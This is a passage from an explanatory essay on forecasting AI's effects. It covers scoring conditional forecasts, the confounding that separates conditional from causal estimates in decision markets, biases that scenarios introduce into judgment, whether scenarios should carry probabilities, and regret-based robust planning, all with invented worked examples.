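Suppose the panel does choose the moderate scenario. Anyone can then compare actual growth with the economists' 2.6%. Their 3.3% for rapid progress might have been excellent or absurd, and nobody will ever know. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, shows why no scoring rule can get around this. For scenario s and outcome y, it splits into two parts:

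ln P(s and y) = ln P(s) + ln P(y | s)

The first part rewards a good forecast of the scenario, and the second rewards a good forecast of the outcome in that scenario. Forecasts for the other scenarios don't appear in the formula.

Forecasters have little reason to think hard about unlikely branches, because a conditional forecast is scored only if its condition is met. Under the Brier score, someone who reports a probability 50 points away from their real belief can expect to score 0.5² = 0.25 worse than if they had reported it honestly. For a conditional forecast, that expected loss is multiplied by the chance of the condition, so for a scenario with a 14% chance it falls to 0.035. The median economist gave universal basic income a 0.4% chance of being introduced by the end of 2026, which would reduce the expected loss to 0.001. Honesty is still the best strategy, but it improves the expected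 score very little. Unlikely branches are often the ones a planner most wants to ask about, because nobody has much experience of them.

Asking many conditional questions helps because some conditions will be met, which lets forecasters build a track record. But that record will mostly cover likely conditions, and someone who forecasts well in ordinary circumstances may do badly in strange ones. Karger and colleagues also asked short-term questions, including unemployment in March 2026 and the revenue of the top AI company at the end of the year. Long before 2030, those answers will show who forecasts well in general, but they can't show who understands what rapid progress would do.

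The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to find out over time whose predictions about AI are most accurate. It should score forecasts of capabilities separately from forecasts of their effects on society. An economist who gave rapid progress a 5% chance would score poorly on capabilities if it happened, but might still have given the best forecast of growth in that scenario. A planner who already had good evidence about capabilities would want to hear that economist's forecasts of the effects.

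## Why a conditional forecast does not show what a policy would do

Suppose forecasters put the chance of serious harm from AI at 16% if governments pause its development and 5% if they don't. These forecasts mean only that harm is more common in futures with a pause, though a legislator could easily misread them as a warning against pausing. Governments might pause mostly when AI is already dangerous, and the pause might make each of those futures safer.

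"Harm is likely in worlds where society does X" is a different claim from "doing X makes harm likely". The first comes from conditioning, which means supposing that one learns X has happened and updating every other belief, including beliefs about why it happened. The second needs an intervention, which means supposing that someone makes X happen while the usual causes of X stay as they were. Statisticians write the first probability as P(harm | X) and the second as P(harm | do(X)).

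### A pause that halves the risk and looks harmful

All the numbers in this example are invented. AI is dangerous with probability 0.3. Governments pause with probability 0.8 if it is dangerous and 0.1 if it isn't. If AI is dangerous, the chance of harm is 0.4 without a pause and 0.2 with one. If it isn't, the chances are 0.02 and 0.01. So a pause halves the risk in both cases. In 10,000 futures, one would expect:

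| | Futures | Futures with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI, pause | 2,400 | 480 |
| Dangerous AI, no pause | 600 | 240 |
| Safe AI, pause | 700 | 7 |
| Safe AI, no pause | 6,300 | 126 |

"Safe" here means not dangerous in the sense above, since some harm still occurs. Harm occurs in 487 of the 3,100 futures with a pause, or about 16%, and in 366 of the 6,900 without one, or about 5%. A forecaster who gave those two figures would be accurate.

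To find out what a pause does, the planner imposes it on all 10,000 futures, and then prevents it in all of them:

P(harm | do(pause)) = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 6.7%

P(harm | do(no pause)) = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 13.4%

Conditioning uses the same risks with different weights. AI is dangerous in 77% of the futures where governments pause, so the first line becomes 0.77 × 0.2 + 0.23 × 0.01, or about 16%. Without a pause, AI is dangerous in only 9% of futures. Danger is a cause of both the pause and the harm, so statisticians would call it a confounder.

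The conditional figures are still the right ones for people who observe a pause but don't decide whether to impose it. An insurer that knows nothing about AI except that governments have just paused it should raise its estimate of harm from 8.5%, the average over all the futures, to 16%, because the pause is evidence of danger. A legislature deciding whether to impose a pause, with no better evidence about the danger, should compare 6.7% with 13.4%.

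Confounding can also make an effect look smaller without reversing its sign. In the earlier calculation for the office-work grid, governments were more likely to prepare when progress was fast. With those probabilities, a forecaster would expect about 65 vacancies in prepared countries and 52 in unprepared ones, a gap of 13 points. Imposing preparation on every trajectory gives 68 and preventing it gives 49.5, so the true effect is 18.5 points. The forecasts would understate the benefit by about a third, and a reader couldn't detect the error from the forecasts alone.

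### The same mistake with scenarios

To make a pause believable, a scenario writer has to give the government a reason for it, and the obvious reason is evidence that AI is dangerous. A scenario without a pause needs no such evidence. Readers who compare the two will then see the pause paired with the AI that seems more dangerous, much as forecasters would. In the Centre for Future Generations' set, for example, governments cooperate in the scenario where an AI system escapes and commits fraud. Checking scenarios for consistency can make this problem worse, because it removes pairings of policy and circumstance that seem unlikely, and a fair comparison needs some of them.

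The remedy is to write the unlikely story too, in which AI is just as dangerous and governments carry on.

Karger and colleagues estimate that AI could eliminate about 10 million jobs, based on a 4.2-point gap in labour force participation between their slow and rapid scenarios for 2050. They caution that this gap is not "a cleanly identified causal effect" of AI capabilities.

The two scenarios could also differ in policy. Many respondents thought rapid progress would make new laws more likely in the long run, especially universal basic income. The economists also expected a basic income to lower participation. Some of the 4.2 points could therefore come from governments' response to AI, and that part would shrink if governments responded differently. To estimate AI's effect under today's laws, a planner would have to subtract that part, but the survey doesn't show how large it is.

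### Betting on policies

The dispute over this problem is sharpest among people who want to use prediction markets to make decisions. In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and that a policy become law when betting market prices clearly indicate that it would raise that measure. One market would price welfare if the policy passes and another if it doesn't, and bets would be refunded as usual in the market whose condition isn't met.

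Hanson argues that markets are very good at collecting what people know. Orange juice futures, for instance, improve on the US government's weather forecasts for Florida. Hanson (2013) adds in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* that anyone who accepts policy advice from statistical regressions on GDP should accept similar advice from markets. That seems fair, but economists distrust a regression that omits a shared cause and would have the same reason to distrust the market price.

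*Prediction Markets are Confounded* argued in 2015 that a conditional forecast does not show what a policy would do. Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, illustrates the problem with a real market that used play money. Traders put the chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and the prices implied 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thinks the obvious explanation, that a no-fly zone would lead to escalation, is probably right. But a declaration would also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and such leaders might take other dangerous steps. The prices don't show how much of the gap comes from the no-fly zone itself and how much from what declaring it would reveal about the leaders.

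Specifying the timing in the question removes part of the difficulty. If the question is about a pause next month and harm over the following five years, the harm can't have caused the pause, but the same underlying danger could still cause both.

A government could also promise to do whatever the market recommends, so that officials' private reasons no longer affect the decision. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight uses two coins to argue that prices would still be wrong. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. A contract on either coin pays $1 for heads. When trading ends, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. A is more likely to land heads, but traders will pay more for B if they expect to learn which kind of coin it is before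 trading ends. If B always lands heads, they win. If it always lands tails, its price collapses and they get a refund.

A user of the prediction site Manifold ran this market, with the secret due to come out 24 hours before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that Coin B rose to about 90%. It still compares the flaw to gerrymandering, a real problem that good design can limit.

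Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, takes a similar view. Hanson agrees that the price was badly biased but blames a particular sequence, in which traders set a price, new information arrives, and only then does someone decide. By the time the Manifold market closed, the secret was out and the price was right. Dynomight's answer was a version with no fixed closing date. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1-in-30 chance that the organiser reveals coin B's nature. The close is then equally likely to come before or after the revelation, so a contract on B is worth

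0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) ≈ $0.74

where the top is the chance that the organiser flips B and gets heads, and the bottom is the chance of flipping B at all. If the market closes before the revelation, it picks B, and it would do so even if coin A landed heads 70% of the time. Hanson would fix this by holding a fresh market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option.

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson accepts that conditional and causal estimates can differ, but only when the decision rests on information that the prices don't contain. He calls this problem rare and advises letting the market decide or letting insiders trade, and clearly announcing the moment of decision.

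The problem Hanson warns about looks common in AI policy. A government would probably decide on a pause after seeing classified briefings or a developer's unreleased test results, months after most forecasters had given their answers. Hanson's remedies might suit a company that runs its own market on whether to replace its chief executive, but they don't help with a public question about a treaty, because no government has promised to follow the forecast and few officials could legally bet on it.

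In markets that always choose the top-rated option, a well-informed trader with no stake in the policy can also profit by getting a worse option chosen, a point *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) credits to Othman and Sandholm. Suppose the market correctly gives a pause a 60% chance of a good outcome and gives licensing 30%, but the trader knows that licensing's true chance is 50%. Raising the price of licensing contracts to 50 cents earns nothing, because the pause still wins and the market refunds all bets on licensing. If the trader keeps buying until the price reaches 61 cents, licensing is chosen. The contracts bought below 50 cents can then earn more on average than those bought above 50 cents lose.

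### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to write the reason for the policy into the question. A planner can ask about harm if governments pause because of a dispute over electricity prices, which has little to do with how dangerous the systems are, instead of asking about harm "if governments pause". Dynomight describes Hanson's version for elections, a market that counts only if the vote is so close that the result is almost a matter of luck. A planner could ask about a pause that passes or fails by two votes.

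These conditions are much rarer than a pause of any kind, so there will seldom be a chance to test the forecasts. The reason for a pause can also change its effect. If a pause passed by two votes, for example, developers might prepare to restart because they expect the next legislature to repeal it.

A planner can instead hold the shared cause fixed by asking for forecasts with and without a pause, first assuming that AI is dangerous and then assuming that it is safe. In the pause example, the probabilities would be 20% with a pause and 40% without one if AI is dangerous, and 1% and 2% if it is safe, which would show that a pause halves the probability in both cases. To combine the four forecasts into a single figure, the planner also needs the probability that AI is dangerous.

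The trouble is that someone has to be able to tell whether AI was dangerous. Imagine using a safety test that is right 80% of the time, while governments decide on better evidence:

| Test result | Harm with a pause | Harm without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 19% | 12% |
| Safe | 10% | 3% |

The pause still looks harmful in both rows. Controlling for a poorly measured shared cause removes only some of the bias, so a planner who had controlled for the test would trust the estimate too much. Controlling for the wrong variable also biases the estimate. If forecasters held fixed the amount of computing power in use after the pause, they would hide much of the benefit, because a pause works partly by reducing that amount.

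Random decisions break the link between a policy and its causes. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 20, a coin flip decides the policy and the bets count. Otherwise, everyone gets a refund and the decision maker can use the prices to choose. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that partly random decision rules can reward honest forecasts, and such rules can still favour the better options most of the time. *Replication Markets* (2020), which covers forecasts of whether scientific results will hold up, describes a simple version in which each study has a 5% chance of being repeated. Payouts for the selected studies are multiplied by 20, the inverse of that chance, so that traders have a reason to forecast every study even though only about 1 in 20 is repeated.

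This works well for choosing which experiments to repeat, but no legislature would pause AI on a coin flip. Hanson's milder suggestion is to reject at random about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass. In the pause example, that would raise the ordinary forecast of harm without a pause only slightly, from 5.3% to 5.9%. The forecast has to be about the random rejections alone, as a commenter on Hanson's post also noted. Harm follows 31% of those, compared with 16% of the pauses that go ahead, which again shows that a pause halves the risk. The drawback is that one wanted pause in 20 doesn't happen, and the risk in that case doubles.

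Random decisions can be much rarer than that. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes deciding at random 0.1% of the time and cancelling the bets otherwise. (EDT is evidential decision theory, the view that one should choose the action that would be the best news.) A market that needed a $10,000 subsidy to attract traders would then need $10 million, which would nearly always be refunded. The post argues that an insurer could supply the money for little more than $10,000, but commenters object that tying up so much capital is expensive. The method also works only if the decision maker agrees to it, and a company worried that a competitor will sue can't make the competitor decide at random.

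Asking respondents directly for a policy's effect avoids this problem. For each of six policies, Karger and colleagues told respondents to estimate the effect in isolation and to set aside the conditions, political or otherwise, that might lead to its adoption. The difference between that effect and a conditional forecast could be large. If none of the policies passed, economists expected 61% of adults to be in the labour force in 2030, or 60% with rapid AI progress, and they expected a basic income to lower either figure by two points. If Congress would pass a basic income only when progress was rapid, a forecast conditional on its passing would be about 58%. That is three points below 61%, but only two of those points come from the basic income, and the other comes from rapid AI progress.

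The drawback is that nobody can ever observe the answer. If Congress passes a basic income, nobody can see what labor force participation would have been without it, so a forecaster who is wrong about the effect may never find out. Respondents may also forget the instruction, or have no clear idea of how the policy would work. Planners can ask for written reasons and check whether they describe what the policy does or only the circumstances in which it would pass. Where a trial exists, such as one that offers retraining to some laid-off workers by lottery, planners can first score the forecasters on how well they predict its results. No such trial exists for an international pause on AI, so the estimate is only as good as the forecasters' understanding of how a pause would work.

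## What scenarios do to judgment, and whether they should carry probabilities

People who estimate the effect of a pause, or the chance of rapid progress, have often just read a story about it. The story may remind them of something important, but it can also raise their estimates without giving them any evidence. This risk matters for a long-running dispute among scenario writers over whether to publish probabilities with their stories or leave readers to form their own.

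### Why detail makes a future seem likelier

For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

A and B together can't be more likely than A alone, because P(B | A) can't exceed 1. People often judge that they are, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

Professional forecasters make this mistake too. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some point in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The typical estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The estimate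 for a 30% fall in American oil consumption rose from 0.22% to 0.36% when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices.

No forecaster saw both versions of a question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. This makes the experiment more like real scenario planning, because someone who reads a scenario rarely sees the same outcome without the story. The two estimates can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. Perhaps the invasion story misled people, or those who didn't read it hadn't thought of a reason for a suspension.

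Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed when it needs a series of likely steps, and underestimate the chance of failure when there are many unlikely ways to fail. Suppose an AI storyline has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the ones before. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If a company's plan to hand its accounts to AI agents could fail in ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance, the plan has about a 40% chance of failing.

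Rewording a question can reduce the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher answer to the second question. That share fell to 25% when students instead estimated the number of men out of 100, and to 11% when they also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. A planner could likewise ask in how many of 100 futures unemployment passes 8%, and in how many of those AI is the main cause. Whether this works as well for unfamiliar events in 2030 is unknown.

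### Splitting an outcome into cases

Someone might put the chance that office vacancies halve by 2030 at 20%. If asked separately about a halving caused mainly by AI, one caused mainly by a recession and one with some other main cause, the same person might give answers that add up to 35%. Tversky and Derek Koehler called splitting an outcome in this way "unpacking". *Support Theory* (1994) predicts that unpacking an outcome raises its judged probability and that unpacking the alternatives lowers it, and reports experiments that confirm both. A scenario set with three disasters and one uneventful future could therefore make disaster seem more likely, and the opposite balance could make it seem unlikely.

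Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent almost 20 years collecting predictions from political experts, reported a test of this in his book *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins describes the test in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The experts first answered a simple question about whether Canada would break up. They then gave a probability to each of many detailed scenarios, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. The probabilities for the simple question added up to 100%, as they should, but those for the detailed scenarios added up to 158% on average.

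Tetlock had divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes usually forecast better, but in this exercise their probabilities added up to 209%. The economist Bryan Caplan adds in *Mind Wide Open* that foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected, and that a similar exercise on Japan's economy also led people to raise their estimates for events that never happened. One possible reason is that knowledgeable, open-minded people, whom planners most like to invite to workshops, can think of a plausible route to almost anything.

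Dividing every probability by the total doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an expert gives a breakup 10% and unity 90%. The expert then gives 10% to each of eight routes to a breakup and 30% to each of four versions of unity. The total is 200%, so the planner halves every number. A breakup now has a 40% chance, four times the original estimate. When Tetlock's experts adjusted their own numbers to total 100%, the foxes' accuracy still fell to about the hedgehogs' level.

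The result on accuracy comes from only two topics, and Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting for sovereignty in 1995, so a high estimate for a breakup wasn't absurd. Giving probabilities that add up to 158% is a mistake however events turned out. But Tetlock asked for a probability for every branch, which many scenario planners would advise against. So the exercise is stronger evidence against building up probabilities from detailed stories than against using the stories for other purposes.

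### What 45 minutes of training did

Imagining several futures can also improve forecasts. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) compared almost 1,600 forecasters who were randomly assigned to scenario training, probability training or no training. They were competing in a tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community, and forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Each course took about 45 minutes, at the start of the 2011–12 season.

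The scenario course taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. It also warned them against expecting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that total more than 100%, the error in Tetlock's exercise. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) adds that trainees learned to question their assumptions, identify the main causes, and set a 95% range between the best and worst cases. The probability course taught people to start with how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

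The table shows average Brier scores for people who forecast alone, where lower is better. This version of the score adds the squared errors for every possible outcome, so answering "50%" to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5, not 0.25 as in the version described earlier.

| Training | Question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
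| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Over the whole season, including people who worked in teams, those with scenario training did better than those with no training, and those with probability training did better still. Both differences were statistically significant but modest. Scenario training seems to have helped most in the first week, particularly in teams, where it lowered the average score from 0.42 to 0.36.

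The evidence that both courses helped is stronger than the evidence that one was better than the other. Chang and colleagues analysed the same season using only people who had attempted more than 30 questions. They found that scenario training improved scores by 11% and probability training by 10%, which was not a significant difference. The organisers merged the two courses the following year, so the tournament tested scenario training alone for only one season.

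This short course was quite different from a planning exercise. The trainees didn't spend a day working through one detailed story or choose a strategy for an organisation, and their questions stayed open for an average of 102 days rather than years. They also learned the rules of probability alongside how to use scenarios. The tournament therefore suggests that imagining more futures helps people who then check their numbers, but it doesn't show what happens without that check.

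Some later evidence supports the checking. In the tournament's fourth year, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters which principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts based on comparisons with similar past events were significantly more accurate, while those based on possible accidents and "wildcards" were not. But the forecasters chose when to use each principle, so this doesn't prove that looking for similar events caused the greater accuracy.

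### What planning exercises do to decisions

Evidence about people who make long-term decisions for a living is almost nonexistent, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, which describes a series of workshops meant to provide some. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) report the results in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*.

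American transport agencies invited experts, including company owners, transport executives and government planners, to assess real investments in roads, railways and ports over 30 years. Before seeing any scenario, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios. In the morning, each group discussed its own scenario and voted on how useful each investment would be in it. In the afternoon, the groups compared their results. Everyone answered the original questions again after the morning session and at the end of the day.

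In the first workshop, 55.1% of the 343 judgments had changed by the end, counting changes in either the recommendation or the confidence behind it. The share of judgments in favour of investing fell from 80% to 73%. In the second workshop, 69.5% of 285 judgments changed, but average confidence rose only from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 is certainty.

There was no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. Some people would have given a different answer a few days later without any workshop, so the scenarios probably caused fewer changes than these percentages suggest.

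The direction of the changes is better evidence. Experts became more favourable to an investment if it did well in their assigned scenario, and less favourable if it did badly. Since the assignment was random, their earlier opinions can't easily explain this. The experts may have learned something useful about the investments, but they were advising on the actual next 30 years, and the random assignment contained no information about which future was coming. An agency that showed its experts only one of the scenarios could have shifted their advice toward the investments that did well in it.

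After seeing all the scenarios, the experts preferred more flexible ways of making particular investments. This preference is a sensible response to uncertainty, though nobody will know for decades whether it led to better transport.

Phadnis and colleagues found only three earlier experiments, all with students. In one, business students gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. In another, psychology students became more confident than a control group. The third, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013), tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same option is described. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves.

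*Overcoming strategic persistence* used a business game in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Players who imagined several futures were more likely to switch, partly because they came to believe in the new strategy, although the effect depended on how well they had been doing. In a game, researchers know which choice is right. But switching was always right in this one, so we can't tell whether imagining futures improved players' judgment or just made them more willing to change. A fairer test would include a second game that rewards players for keeping their strategy.

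No study has established that companies do better because they use scenarios. Phadnis and colleagues cite a study that links scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but they point out that stronger companies may be more likely to use scenario planning.

### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities to the OECD's four AI scenarios, and the Government Office for Science assigned none to the UK's five. One argument for leaving them out is deep uncertainty, where experts do not agree on how a system works or how likely its possible outcomes are. AI has no close precedents that could settle either question. Another is that some outcomes, such as new AI regulation, depend partly on what the scenarios' readers do.

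The second argument is about false precision. A figure such as 17% can look like a measurement when it is only somebody's impression. Experts are also often overconfident. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock report in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020) that when political experts were completely certain something would happen, it happened only 80% of the time, and that even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away. A scenario for 2030 falls within that range for someone planning at the end of 2026.

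Opponents of probabilities also worry that planners will neglect unlikely scenarios. If the UK set gave Take-Off a 5% chance, a busy department might prepare only for the others. Yet a 5% chance of losing £40 billion is an expected loss of £2 billion, which would justify a good deal of preparation.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to test whether precise probabilities contain real information or only false precision. Rounding the forecasts to the broad categories that phrases such as "likely" represent made them less accurate, which undermines the idea that vague words are safer than numbers. But most of the questions closed within months, so the result doesn't show that anyone can tell a 40% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 from a 50% chance.

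Long-range forecasts can sometimes be informative. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997, some of them for 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. However, the study deliberately covered things that, unlike AI, change slowly.

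The best argument for publishing probabilities is that readers will assign their own if none are given. They might, for example, treat every scenario as equally likely, which makes each scenario's probability depend on how many the writers happened to include.

| Scenario set | Scenarios with the fastest progress | Chance of the fastest progress if all scenarios are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
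| Government Office for Science | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| OECD | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| World Economic Forum | 2 of 4 | 50% |

The three sets define fast progress differently, but that doesn't explain the differences in the last column. If the World Economic Forum had added a third slow scenario, its figure would have fallen to 40% without any new evidence about AI. Readers could also give most weight to the story they found most vivid, which would be worse.

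Organisations have to divide limited money too. Suppose a ministry can spend its next million on training or on income support. In invented units of benefit, training is worth 3 if AI progress doesn't accelerate and 1 if it does, while income support is worth 1 and 4. If p is the chance of acceleration, the two options are equally good when

3(1 − p) + p = (1 − p) + 4p

which gives p = 40%. A ministry that wants the most benefit on average and chooses training is acting as if the chance were below 40%, whether or not anyone has written down a number. It can refuse to publish a probability, but it can't make the choice without one.

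### How a high-end climate pathway became business as usual

Climate researchers argued 25 years ago about whether scenarios should carry probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 emissions scenarios and declined to say which were more likely. Combined with climate models, they gave a range of 1.4 to 5.8°C of warming by 2100. In *Nature* in 2001, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers couldn't judge how serious the danger was without knowing how likely the top of that range was. He also argued that if the experts didn't estimate the probabilities, less qualified people would.

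Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had helped to write the scenarios, replied that probability in the natural sciences rests on repeated observations, which are impossible for the 21st century. Emissions depend on social and political choices, which don't have frequencies as measurements do. They are right about that kind of probability, but Schneider was asking for experts' degrees of belief, which don't require repetition. People use such degrees of belief whenever they buy insurance against something that has never happened to them.

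Later events mostly support Schneider. The highest of the later concentration pathways, which reaches 8.5 W/m² by 2100, came from the upper end of published scenarios without climate policy. It was published without a probability, and many later studies called it "business as usual". In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this label was misleading, because the pathway would require coal use to increase roughly fivefold by the end of the century. Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the newest set of climate scenarios, now consider emissions that high implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emission trends.

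Researchers also had a good reason to use the pathway, because the effects of strong warming are easier to distinguish from natural variation in a simulation. The mistake was presenting the results as what would happen if nothing changed. A published probability might have discouraged that, but it could also have been wrong. Around 2010, when global emissions were growing fast, experts might well have considered the pathway quite likely. Any probability would have needed a date and regular revision, and probabilities for AI scenarios would need revising much more often.

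### Ranges, rankings and clusters of questions

It makes more sense to give a probability to a broad class of futures, such as those in which capabilities accelerate, than to a detailed storyline. The storyline has almost no chance of coming true in every detail, so its probability tells readers very little, but it can serve as one example of the class. Karger and colleagues took a similar approach when they asked which of three scenarios would best match reality.

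A range is often precise enough. Suppose forecasters put the chance of acceleration between 20% and 50%. In the office-work grid, with the chance of a stall still at 10%, the average gain from preparing is

24.5 − 15p

points, where p is again the chance of acceleration. Anywhere in the range, the gain is between 17 and 21.5 points, so a legislature that wants an average gain of at least 15 can vote for the scheme without a better estimate. But the ministry choosing between training and income support changes its mind at 40%, which is inside the range. For that decision, more work on the forecast might be worth paying for.

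Ranking scenarios is even less demanding for forecasters, but a ranking leaves out the sizes of the gaps. Probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% give the same ranking as 90%, 7% and 3%. Rankings also depend on how the writers divide up the possibilities. Suppose slow progress has a 50% chance, split evenly between two scenarios, and fast progress has a 30% chance and a single scenario. The fast scenario ranks first, even though slow progress is more likely.

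Scoblic and Tetlock propose keeping the long-term stories and putting probabilities on short-term questions. Planners write a cluster of questions whose answers would point towards one scenario or another, and forecasters estimate the probability of each answer. Every question has to pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will AI transform offices?" would fail, but "Will an AI system complete at least half the month-long projects in a named benchmark by June 2027?" would pass, provided that the benchmark exists and has clear rules.

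For a future in which China dominates the world, Scoblic and Tetlock suggest asking whether it will control a particular island in the South China Sea, whether its economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television network will overtake Voice of America among African audiences. Some of these questions are more informative than others. China's growth had been below 10% every year since 2011, so the answer to the growth question was likely to be "no", which would hardly have changed anyone's view of the country's long-term prospects.

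Because forecasters can revise their estimates at any time, planners don't have to wait for the event. Take the question about month-long projects, and suppose that planners consider a "yes" 70% likely if capabilities accelerate, 30% likely if they continue on trend and 5% likely if they stall. With the earlier invented probabilities of 40%, 50% and 10% for the three trajectories, the overall chance of a "yes" is 43.5%. If good forecasters say 60% instead, something in the planners' numbers has to change. Across the other two trajectories together, the chance of a "yes" is about 26%, so if only the probability of acceleration is wrong, its new value satisfies

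0.60 = 0.70p + 0.26(1 − p)

and p rises from 40% to about 77%. But if a "yes" were 90% likely under acceleration, p would be only 53%. The conclusion depends heavily on how strongly each answer points to a scenario, and the planners had to estimate that themselves.

The questions in a cluster also need to differ. With the original numbers, a single "yes" raises the chance of acceleration from 40% to 64%. A "yes" to a second question with the same probabilities would raise it to 81% if the two answers were independent within each trajectory. If the second question only measured the same ability on a similar test, the chance would stay at about 64%, and a planner who treated the answers as independent would be far too confident.

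For AI, planners would benefit from writing one cluster of questions about capabilities and another about society's response. Whether a large bank will let AI approve loans without human review can depend on both. The bank might refuse because the systems make mistakes or because a regulator forbids it, so planners couldn't tell from a "no" whether capabilities had stalled or society was being cautious. They could separate the two by also asking how accurately AI assesses loans in an independent test and whether the regulator will permit unsupervised approval.

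## From scenarios to plans: robust choices, signposts and triggers

A planner with a good set of scenarios can choose the plan that works best in the most likely future, or a robust plan, which does acceptably well across all the scenarios. An adaptive plan starts with limited action and changes as evidence arrives. It can be very robust, but only if someone notices the evidence in time.

Suppose a group of hospitals fears that AI agents will make cyberattacks much worse over the next few years. It buys its software from outside suppliers, so the damage will depend partly on how quickly those suppliers fix flaws. The group can wait, replace all its old systems now, or work in stages, replacing the most exposed systems now and the rest only if warning signs appear. The table shows invented costs for each plan in three worlds, in millions of pounds, counting the work and the damage from attacks.

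| Plan | Capabilities stall | Capabilities continue, suppliers prepare | Capabilities continue, suppliers don't prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Act in full now | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Staged | 10 | 25 | 60 |

Regret is how much worse a plan does in a scenario than the best available plan for that scenario. If capabilities continue and suppliers don't prepare, the best plan is to act in full, which costs 50. Waiting costs 100, so its regret is 50.

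| Plan | Regret: stall | Regret: suppliers prepare | Regret: suppliers don't prepare | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Act in full now | 40 | 15 | 0 | 40 |
| Staged | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The staged plan is the best choice in only one world, but it is within £10 million of the best choice in all the others. A group that wanted to minimise its largest possible regret would choose it.

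Robustness has a price, though. If the three worlds have probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the expected costs are

Wait: 0.85 × 0 + 0.10 × 30 + 0.05 × 100 = 8

Act in full now: 0.85 × 40 + 0.10 × 40 + 0.05 × 50 = 40.5

Staged: 0.85 × 10 + 0.10 × 25 + 0.05 × 60 = 14

Waiting is cheapest on average, and the staged plan costs £6 million more. Like an insurance premium, the extra cost is worth paying if a £100 million loss would close hospitals.

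The choice of plan also depends on how much the group trusts the 85% chance of a stall, which looks far too high after the progress of 2026. If the second world stays twice as likely as the third, the staged plan becomes cheapest on average once the chance of a stall falls below 62.5%. Acting in full is cheapest only if there is a more than 60% chance that capabilities continue and suppliers don't prepare.

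If the group judges robustness by its largest cost instead of its largest regret, it should act in full, because that plan never costs more than 50. A ranking by regret can also change when a new option is added. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme that would cost 100 in each of the first two worlds but only 10 in the third. The group would probably reject it, but it lowers the best available cost in the third world from 50 to 10. The staged plan's largest regret rises to 50, while that of acting in full stays at 40. Acting in full now looks more robust than the staged plan, although neither plan has changed. Planners should therefore check which options are on the list before they trust a ranking by regret.

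### Finding the conditions under which a plan fails

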